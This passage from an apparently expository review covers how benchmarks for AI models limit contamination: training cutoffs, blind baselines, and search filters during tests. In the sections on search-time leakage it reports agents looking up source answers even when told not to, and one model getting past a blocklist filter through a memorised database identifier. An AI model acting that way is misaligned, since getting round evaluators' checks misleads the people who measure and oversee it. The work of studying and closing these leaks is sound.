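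A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that it knows events or documents. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated it for early open models using 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. They collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on these versions. Low perplexity suggests that the model has trained on that text or something close to it, so they took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

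For Pythia and two other models trained on a collection called the Pile, the lowest point was around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, it was in 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Recent crawls of the web contain many old pages, and filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

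An effective cutoff earlier than the reported one does not harm a live benchmark, because items from after the reported cutoff are still new to the model. But the earlier date is not a safe choice for T. RedPajama best matched the 2019 version of Wikipedia, but had also trained on text from 2023. A builder who used 2019 as its cutoff would have let in more than three years of material that the model might have seen.

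Cheng and colleagues also found that leaving out a website does not keep out its content. The developers of a model called FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's pages, but copies on other sites remained in the training data. A company that left out arXiv could still train on a paper's main result from a blog post or a university's news page.

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which outsiders cannot get for many commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions instead. A model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, or about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. One was about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. The model that drafted the questions also scored each response from 0 to 2 for agreement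 with the reference answer. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a tested model's average score changed abruptly. The table compares these dates with the cutoff the developer reported and the one the model gave when asked.

| Model | Cutoff reported by the developer | Detected drops in score | Cutoff given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | September 2021 |
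| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 |

Asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff. The dates developers reported were better, and for most of the models in the study the last drop in score came in the reported month or earlier. Scores can also drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a first round of training ended in early 2023 and that later rounds added a smaller amount of newer text.

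The late drops are the worrying ones for a live benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo still had some knowledge of events seven months after its reported cutoff. For Grok 3 and Grok 4, the last drop came only weeks after the reported month. That gap could be an estimation error, since there were only about seven questions a week. But a clean window that opens the day after the reported cutoff has no margin for an error of even a few weeks.

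These tests cannot establish T, because they estimate the earliest date on which the training data could plausibly have ended, and a builder needs the latest date to rule out leakage. A model may also score low despite knowing the answers, since developers train some models to decline questions about events after a stated date. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. The questions also concern stories that appeared in an average of ten news outlets, so a model that knows nothing of the news from March 2026 may still have trained on one mathematics paper from that month.

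### Data added after the reported cutoff

After training a model on text from the web, developers train it further on example conversations, ratings of responses and problems with checkable answers. This post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and some of its data may be newer than the reported cutoff. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dates of their studies and the published cutoffs do not rule out exposure through post-training data.

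Suppose the company behind Model A bought a set of recently solved mathematics problems in April 2026 and used them in post-training. If the lantern theorem was among them, Model A could have memorised the answer before it went on sale in May. The reported cutoff of 31 January might still be accurate for the web text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge of early 2022 may have come from similar later training, although the questions cannot show its source.

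A company can also update a model after release. If it replaced Model A in July with a version trained on newer text under the same name, a test in August would be of a different model from the one in the documentation. Users who access the model over the internet might not notice.

A model's release date is a safer cutoff than the reported one, if the builder can do without a few months of papers. For a model whose weights anyone can download, Pęzik and colleagues call the release date a hard upper bound. The downloaded file does not change, so it cannot contain anything from a paper that first appeared after the release, and the builder does not have to trust the reported cutoff. A result from LiveCodeBench also supports using the release date, since a DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply only on problems from after its release. The release date is less reliable for a model that runs on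 the company's own servers, because the builder has to trust the company not to change the model.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Benchmark builders would not need new papers if they could instruct a model to answer as if it were, say, January 2020, because they could then use all the literature published since that date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o with three sets of questions.

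The first set asks directly for facts that have changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second asks for the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not a video platform. The third asks about events that were affected by something after the pretended cutoff. A model answering as of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

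On average, the instructions worked for 82.5% of the direct facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but for only 19.2% of the events that depended on later ones. The models usually suppressed a fact when asked for it directly, but still used it when it mattered indirectly. A research item resembles the indirect case, because a solver who knows that the answer for lantern graphs is seven can look for a network that needs seven colours instead of trying to prove that six are enough, without citing the paper.

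Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on the third set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on about half. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on earlier instructions with two prompts based on recall, and the gains were largest on this kind of question. But success only shows that the model gave the answer that suited the earlier date. The later knowledge is still in the model, and in a test of mathematical ability nobody can tell how much it helped.

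Economic forecasting provides further evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes experiments in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking parts of the input nor telling the model to respect a historical boundary prevented this. Li and colleagues cite both lines of evidence as their reason for using studies that are actually newer than the models.

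### Practice on questions from older papers

Even if D and T are both correct, they only rule out memorised answers. A model may still guess a finding without having seen the paper, or find the answer through a search tool during the test. It may also have been trained on very similar questions. ArXivMath's method is public and arXiv holds decades of papers, so a developer can make thousands of training questions in the same format from papers published before the cutoff.

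Dekoninck and colleagues ran the pipelines for ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv on older papers and obtained almost 6,000 questions. They had a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-35B, respond to the questions, then trained a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-2B, on the responses. On questions from April and May 2026, the small model's score rose by 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a version of BrokenArXiv in which it only had to say whether a statement was true or false. Its written reasoning also became much shorter.

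The training set came from older papers, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the gains. The small model may have become better at research mathematics or at this form of question. The difference between the two gains suggests that the form matters. In April and May, a language model was still making BrokenArXiv's false statements by altering true ones. A model that has seen thousands of altered theorems may learn what alterations look like, which is useful for the test but not for doing mathematics.

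The experiment has no comparison that would settle this. The small model learned from a larger model's responses, which often helps regardless of where the questions come from. Training a second copy in the same way on an equal number of ordinary mathematics problems would show how much of the gain came from the training pipeline rather than the questions. The result also may not hold for the strongest models, which have had far more training in mathematics and have less to gain from a few thousand examples.

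Short answers make this sort of practice easier. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that FrontierMath's numerical and symbolic answers can be marked automatically, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The same is true of ArXivMath. A builder can reduce the problem by changing the form of the questions, as happened in August 2026, but not by choosing newer papers.

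### Answers withheld from publication

*First Proof* tests models before the answers are public, so it does not rely on the cutoff. Abouzaid and colleagues contributed ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and none of the answers had appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. They released the questions for anyone to try, along with encrypted answers, and published the solutions about a week later, on 13 February 2026.

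During that week, a model's training cutoff did not matter. ArXivMath has to keep models off the internet, but these researchers did not, because there was no paper to find. They could therefore test models with search tools, which is closer to how mathematicians work. The protection ended for every model when the solutions came out, and the ten questions have since been ordinary dated items with 13 February 2026 as D.

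The questions could still have leaked, because the researchers had tried them on systems from Google and OpenAI when choosing which to use. They turned off the option to share their chats for training, but by their account Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep chats for longer after removing the link to the user, and Google could keep chats its human reviewers had read for up to three years. The chats contained the questions and the systems' attempts, but the researchers say they tried throughout to keep their own answers private, so the risk to the answers was small.

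A benchmark's answers can be hidden from the public but available to a model developer. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. This does not mean that OpenAI trained on them, but an outsider comparing its models with others on FrontierMath has to trust the company not to have done so, much as the user of a dated benchmark has to trust a reported cutoff.

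Withheld answers are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. The answers are proofs, which experts have to grade, and the questions cannot be reused once the solutions are public. The first ten questions were too few to count as a benchmark, and the researchers did not grade the responses. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models. This batch also had ten problems, and experts judged both the correctness and the writing quality of the solutions, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). By contrast, ArXivMath gets dozens of questions from a single month's papers.

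Withholding the answers also does not stop a company from training a model on the lemmas of thousands of older papers, which might help with *First Proof* as it might with LemmaBench. However, the questions vary more in form than ArXivMath's, and requiring a full proof leaves less room for lucky guesses.

### From "contamination-free" to "contamination-limited"

Early live benchmarks claimed in their titles to be free of contamination. LiveCodeBench used the phrase "contamination free" in 2024, and the first MathArena paper, in 2025, described its competitions as "uncontaminated". LiveBench also used "contamination-free" when it appeared in June 2024, but White and colleagues later changed this to "contamination-limited".

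The later wording is more accurate. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update, so most questions in an edition have been used before, and even the new ones depend on reported cutoffs that outsiders cannot verify. Dekoninck and colleagues now say that they limit contamination, and Li and colleagues say that their controls reduce the risk. BioStudyBench also publishes the cutoff of every model it tests beside the dates of its source studies, so readers can work out which comparisons are affected if a developer later corrects a cutoff.

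## Answers a model can guess without having seen the paper

A publication date after the cutoff can show that a model never saw an answer, but the answer may still be easy to predict. Suppose a paper from September 2026 finds that frail people in a survey of older Chinese adults were more likely to die over the following decade. A model whose training data end in June cannot have memorised that finding. It could still get full marks by downloading the survey and analysing it, or simply by guessing that frail people die sooner.

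Benchmark builders can measure guessing with a blind baseline, the score a model gets when it has the question but not the data, figure or tools needed to work out the answer. LiveXiv's text-only filter used blind answers to remove questions. BioStudyBench uses them to choose its tasks and then as a control for every model it tests.

### Blind guesses on 2,131 biomedical papers

Li and colleagues started with 404,019 PubMed records and removed reviews, editorials and case reports. From the rest, GPT-6 Luna selected studies that only analysed existing data, made one main claim that a program could score, and used data an outsider could obtain. This left 2,131 papers. For each one, a model wrote a neutral question that named the population, the dataset and the variables but not the result.

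The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol only these questions, all from papers published after its cutoff. They prompted it to answer as if a colleague had asked it to bet on the result before the analysis. Sol predicted the direction of each association, whether it would be statistically significant, and a numerical value. It also reported whether it recognised each finding, answering no for 1,814 and unsure for the other 317.

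Sol matched both the direction and the significance of 83% of the 1,673 findings where the paper reported an association. It matched only 16% of the 101 null findings, where the paper reported none. Its numerical guess fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) in 52% of the 1,313 cases that allowed a comparison.

Sol did almost as well on the non-null findings it reported as unfamiliar, matching 81% of them. That is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model may draw on a paper in its training data and still report the finding as unfamiliar. But the dates make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the matches.

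### Why published results are easy to guess

About 94% of the findings in this comparison were non-null. Always predicting a significant result and guessing its direction at random would match half of the non-null findings and none of the null ones. Sol predicted direction much better than that, but it also tended to predict significant effects, doing so for 61% of the papers that had found none.

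Publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than null ones, helps explain this pattern. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* combined four groups of studies that researchers had followed from the start. The odds of publication were 2.4 times as high for significant results, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.18 to 4.88. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a starker case, in which 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published but only 48% of negative ones were. At those rates, if equal numbers of trials were positive and negative, readers would see about two positive results for every negative one.

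A language model learns from this filtered literature, and the benchmark's labels come from it too. Guessing that a result is significant is therefore a good strategy on the benchmark, even if it would work less well across all the studies that researchers carry out.

Researchers also publish the same result repeatedly. Many of the 2,131 papers use NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper, with only minor changes such as different survey years. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. A seventh might appear after a model's training cutoff, but the model could still guess its result correctly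 because one of the earlier papers was in its training data.

Sol's results by data source fit this explanation. It matched 93% of non-null findings from CHARLS, a survey of older people in China, and 87% of those from NHANES, but only 62% of those from Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic differences to look for causes. Li and colleagues point out that the genetic data in Mendelian randomisation vary from study to study.

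A predictable finding can also be false. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) collected 28 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to depression. When they corrected for the number of associations tested, only 13 of the 28 links remained significant. Matching the labels for the other 15 shows that a model can predict what such papers tend to report.

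### From 2,131 papers to 25 tasks

Li and colleagues used Sol's guesses as a recall screen. Another automated review was given each paper's record and Sol's guess, and could not give a paper its top rating if Sol had matched the direction and significance of the result. The review also marked down papers with borderline results, loosely defined variables or data that are hard to obtain. It kept 35 papers. The researchers then excluded two on scientific grounds and eight because they could not get the data, which left 25 tasks.

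In one task, the agent, a model that can run programs and use tools, estimates how common night work is among employed Brazilians. In another, it tests whether blood magnesium levels are associated with depressive symptoms. The agent is told which dataset to use but has to find the files, read the documentation, prepare the records and write the analysis. It has up to 300 turns and 90 minutes. It passes a task if its main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent's result must match its direction and significance.

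Each model attempts every task three times with data and tools, and three times with only the question and the answer format. Runs that time out or return no answer count as failures. The first two columns below are the published pass rates, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Blind baseline | With data and tools | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
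| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 55 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 47 | 88% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 55 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 51 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 51 | 67% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40 | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32 | 42% |

Astra made 75 attempts in each condition. It passed 71 with data and tools and 38 without, so the gain is 33 attempts, or 44 percentage points. Gemini also passed 71 with data and tools but only 30 blind, a gain of 55 points. This doesn't make Gemini the better analyst, because Astra had failed only 37 blind attempts and could not have gained more than 37. Dividing the gain by the most the model could have gained corrects for this:

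share of possible gain = (score with data − blind score) / (100 − blind score)

For Astra this is 44.0 / 49.3, or 89%, and for Gemini it is 54.7 / 60.0, or 91%. With 25 tasks, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Qwen's 42% is meaningful, because the models with similar blind scores all gained more.

The gain is a conservative estimate of what the data and tools contributed, because Astra may have analysed the data properly on tasks it could also have guessed, and passing those tasks is not evidence that it did. Some of the gain may also come from reading instead of analysis, since the tools include literature search.

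A failure does not always mean a bad analysis either. On the magnesium task, GLM 5.3 obtained an odds ratio of 0.922, compared with 0.92 in the paper, and wrote that there was no significant association. It then entered the direction as "negative" in the answer form, which did not match the paper's null result.

The models still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks blind, although the recall screen was meant to remove guessable findings. The screen relied on the guesses of one model, Sol, and a finding that Sol missed may be easy for another model, or for Sol on a second try. More than half of the tasks also ask for a number, and a rough guess can pass when the confidence interval is wide. One example in the screening instructions is a hepatitis C prevalence of 3.5%, with an interval from 1.9% to 5.7%, so a guess of 2% or 5% would pass.

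Blind baselines may also rise as models improve. *TasteVal* (2026) found that models predicting the scores of AI experiments had already closed half the gap between a simple forecast that repeats the last score and the best achievable forecast. Each new generation of models therefore needs its own blind test.

### Two benchmarks with very different scores

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each abstract is paired with a copy in which the main result has been changed, for example by reversing an effect or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The solver has to pick the original. Language models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, where random guessing would give 50%.

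The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, the less surprising text, as the model's choice, rather than asking the model for an answer. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that contained the change, so they evidently used the background and methods as well and were not just responding to clumsy editing. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the results, because a small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch without the test abstracts still beat the human experts.

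A model can use a paper's methods to guess its results without reasoning about them as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This fits the view that the models had learned which results usually accompany which methods, and those patterns are enough to guess well about a new paper.

For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after 31 March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26% without web search, and human experts scored about 20% on questions from their own subfields. GPT-5.2's reported training cutoff is five months after the benchmark's starting date, so it may have trained on some of the papers. If it did, the benefit was small, since it scored 20.6%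 on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard.

The models were also poor at judging which of their predictions to trust. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome, although it was higher on questions that the experts rated predictable.

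### Field, format and selection

Much of the difference between 81% and 20% comes from the answer format. BrainBench shows the solver the correct result beside one alternative. In SciPredict, 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, 32% require a written prediction and 28% require a number within a set range. If every multiple-choice question had one correct option, random guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers, accuracy fell for almost every model family.

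A question with fewer options can be harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned scientific advances into several kinds of question. GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, but was right on only 49% of yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date. A model can recognise a sensible method without being able to predict whether anyone will make it work in time.

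How easily results can be predicted also varies by field. SciPredict's human experts got 26.0% of the physics questions right, 23.2% in biology and 8.8% in chemistry. Some behavioural results are far easier to predict. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions and gender. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. People have long experience of how others react, and models are trained on a great deal of writing about it, while the yield of a new chemical reaction may depend on details that no text records.

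The choice of experiments can matter as much as either. Given the experts' range from 5% to 80% on SciPredict, a builder could produce almost any average by changing the share of predictable experiments. In *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models rank experiments by their measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The builders avoided series in which the outcome simply rises or falls with one setting, because a model could score well by extending the trend. They then chose the 100 public tasks partly by difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot.

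On these tasks, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measurements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents could search the web and run simulations for up to eight hours, but were forbidden to look up the results. Extra effort did not detectably help. The agents' rankings agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), which suggests that the agents relied on the same rules of thumb.

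### The cost of removing guessable items

Removing guessable items leaves a sample with a higher share of surprising results, which may be less likely to hold up. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that the chance a reported finding is true depends partly on the share of tested relationships in a field that are real. In an invented example, researchers test 100 expected associations, of which 50 are real, and 100 surprising ones, of which 10 are real. Their tests detect 80% of the real associations and wrongly report 5% of the others. About 94% of the expected associations they report would then be real, compared with 64% of the surprising ones.

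Among the expected associations, they report 40 real and an average of 2.5 false, so 94% of the reported findings are true. Among the surprising ones, they report 8 real and 4.5 false, so only 64% are true. A screen that keeps mostly surprising findings would therefore raise the share of false labels even if every paper followed the same standards. This argument does not apply to null findings, which a recall screen also tends to keep because models often predict an effect.

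A false finding distorts scores most when the model has to predict the result of a new experiment. If the published result was a fluke, a model that correctly predicted the usual outcome is marked wrong. In BioStudyBench, the agent analyses the same data as the paper, so it should find the same chance pattern and can still reach the published answer. The greater risk there is that a result is surprising because the researchers made an unusual choice in their analysis, and an agent that made a more standard choice would fail. The review reduces this risk by favouring standard definitions, clearly significant results and null results from large samples.

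Even with correct labels, a screened benchmark no longer shows how often a model would reproduce a typical new finding. A builder could add a random sample of unscreened papers and report blind baselines for both sets. But Sol matched about 79% of all findings, null and non-null, in the blind study, so data and tools could add at most about 21 points on such a sample. Telling good analysts apart on it would require far more than 25 tasks, and each run can take up to 90 minutes.

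## Leakage through search tools and databases during the test

A model that can search the web can find answers that were not in its training data. In the lantern-graph example, Model A's training data end in January 2026 and the paper appears in March. If a tester lets Model A search the web in May, it can look up "lantern graph", open the paper and copy the answer from the abstract. The answer leaks even though the publication date and the cutoff are both correct. Choosing newer papers doesn't prevent this, because the answers to any benchmark made from published papers are online on the day of the test.

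### How often agents find the answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that run many searches before they answer. They used six public medical question sets, including some that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, the open agent Tongyi Deep Research found a page with both the question and its answer. Its working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% one step later. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong.

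A leaked answer adds little to a score if the model would have been right without it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 11 problems in a web-search test by unintended means, and when Anthropic reran them with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, but they assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard.

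The items in a live benchmark are too new to be on exam sites, so the main danger is that a search finds the source paper. Another agent in the study, Valyu Deep Research, leaked none of the 100 MedQA questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed instead of the general web. On PubMedQA, which is made from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%. Using a scholarly search tool therefore doesn't protect against leakage when the items come from scholarly papers.

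### Testing without the internet

The simplest remedy is to cut off the model's internet access. In MathArena's first research benchmarks, most models had no tools. Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have run each model in its developer's coding program, such as Codex for OpenAI's models, inside a sealed container with Python and SageMath. The models can, for example, test a guess on thousands of small networks, but they cannot open arXiv.

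Testing models offline suits ArXivMath because each item contains every definition the solver needs. It still changes the task, since a mathematician would look up known theorems and an offline model has to remember them. Offline testing is impossible for some other subjects. For example, an agent cannot reproduce a finding from a national health survey without downloading the survey.

### BioStudyBench's search controls

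Li and colleagues let their agents search the literature because the agents need to know how earlier studies defined variables and handled the data. The controls work as follows:

1. The agent searches through tools for particular databases, including PubMed, Europe PMC and ClinicalTrials.gov. General web search is off.
2. Each tool adds the date limit to the query it sends to the database.
3. The tool checks the date of every record that comes back and drops any that are too late.
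4. It also removes forward links, such as lists of papers that cite an older study, because these could lead to the source paper.
5. A blocklist for each task covers the source paper's identifiers and its addresses on the publisher's site.
6. The agent's own programs can reach only approved hosts for data and software, such as the servers of US health agencies. The paper's findings are stored outside the agent's workspace.
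7. After the run, an audit looks up every identifier the agent encountered or cited from memory in Europe PMC and Crossref, and flags any publication that first appeared after the cutoff.

The repeated date checks are necessary because some databases give papers a false date of 1 January. These dates are harmless when choosing source papers but dangerous in a search, because a paper from September 2026 dated 1 January 2026 would pass a limit set in June. Checking the same wrong date twice would not catch the error, so the audit against other databases is important.

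The tools returned 8,071 records over 17,429 calls, and none was dated after the cutoff. Because the tools drop records with later dates, this result mainly confirms that the filter worked as designed. The check also relies on the listed dates, so it would miss a record from after the cutoff that carries an earlier date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that limits on dates and hosts cannot guarantee that every source is free of the answer.

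### Blocking the source on the open web

SciConBench, introduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), allows much wider searches. The researchers built it from Cochrane reviews, which collect and weigh the research on a medical question. The agent gets the question and has to write the conclusion. The main comparison uses 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the first models tested.

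The filter blocks search results that come from Cochrane's site, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in the heading, or are dated later than the review. It also blocks any web page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the title. The score, factual F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's statements that the review supports with the share of the review's conclusion that the agent covers.

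| Factual F1 | No search | Filtered search | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.337 | 0.508 |

The filter lowered the score of every system in the main comparison, by 0.020 to 0.172, and removed almost all of Claude's gain from searching. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' performance without the filter came from finding the review itself, which agents did even when told not to. GPT-6.1 Sol has since reached 0.411 with filtered search.

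Some of the drop may occur because the filter also blocks sound medical papers, many of which mention Cochrane if only because their authors searched its library. In a hand check of 150 tool outputs, at most 12% of each tool's blocked outputs were harmless. This is reassuring, but the check covered only about 25 blocked outputs per tool.

The same check showed that the filter had caught every copy of the source reviews but missed a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review. Earlier versions of a review can also get through if their titles differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by requesting a review from Europe PMC's data service with an identifier it had memorised. Jung and colleagues blocked that route and expect to keep revising the rules. A memorised identifier suggests that the review, an earlier version or a citation of it was in the model's training data.

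### Why page dates mislead

A possible alternative to such lists is to limit web searches by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100 pages. A model then scored each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

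| Worst page found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher: later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher: at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher: at least a strong hint | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4: reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the date limit. The model's scores are approximate, since they matched human labels exactly on only 76% of 134 pages, even with 0 and 1 counted as the same score. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

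Pages with later information get past the date filter in several ways. A site may keep updating a page under its original date, as with a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An old article may have a sidebar of current headlines. The stated date may be wrong, as with a page that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak information, since a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there was no war by 2024.

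El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 yes/no questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages rated 3 or 4. They chose only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

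These rates probably overstate the risk for a live benchmark, because world events get far more coverage than a new lemma and because leaks fell from 46% of Google's pages with a 2021 date limit to 27% with a 2025 limit. But a single page is enough to leak an answer. For example, a mathematician's home page may date from 2015 and list a theorem posted last week.

### Checking the text of each result

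*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines a date limit on searches with a check of the text they return. Its 300 forecasting questions are about events whose outcomes were recorded between March and September 2026. For each question, the search covers material up to the day before the recorded date. A second model then reads each result and drops it if it mentions or might mention anything later. This model is given the date limit but not the question or the answer, because a filter given the answer might remove legitimate evidence that pointed to it.

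In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 of the others. A sample of that size could miss a leakage rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 30 more results. An attempt is more likely to contain a leak than a single result is, because each attempt usually includes several results. For four models with published counts, an average of six to eight results per attempt passed the filter. If leaks were spread evenly, 8% to 10% of attempts would include at least one, though not necessarily about the event in question.

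Ma and colleagues also ran these four models with different search rules. The models scored 41 to 45 points out of 100 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search, and 72 to 73 with only a date limit. Each model scored 12.65 to 16.35 points lower with the filter than with only the date limit. That difference is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so two scores are hardly comparable unless the models followed the same search rules.

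The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of what it removed was harmless, such as schedules and predictions for later dates. It once removed a page from September 2025 for being too late, although the limit was in April 2026. Even a filter that works correctly can let an answer through if the benchmark records the wrong date for an event. The benchmark recorded the result of the Monaco Grand Prix under 8 June, so the search allowed pages from 7 June, including a report that named the top three drivers. GPT-5.3 Codex found the report on its low reasoning setting and was right in all three attempts, but on its default setting it answered from general knowledge and was wrong all three times.

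### Databases that already contain the test case

An answer can also leak through a reference database. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) lists the symptoms of rare diseases and cites a source for each entry, often a published case report. Diagnostic programs compare a patient's symptoms with these lists and rank the possible diseases. Researchers often test the programs on patients from case reports. Once HPO's curators have added a test patient's report, the disease's list includes that patient's own symptoms.

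Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured the effect on 991 patients from 154 publications. They ranked diseases for each patient twice, once with the last HPO release before the patient's case report was cited and once with the first release that cited it. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the correct disease ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. It rose from 0.26 with the earlier release to 0.84 with the later one. When they deleted every entry in the later release that cited the report, the score fell to 0.05.

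The last figure is below the starting point partly because competing diseases had gained entries in the meantime. The deletion also removed symptoms that other publications supported. The main estimate of the report's effect, 0.79, is the rise of 0.58 with the report plus the fall of 0.21 without it. The effect was 0.37 when counting only entries that no other publication supported. That is still large, and general growth of the database does not explain it, because scores for comparison publications that HPO did not add changed by only 0.002.

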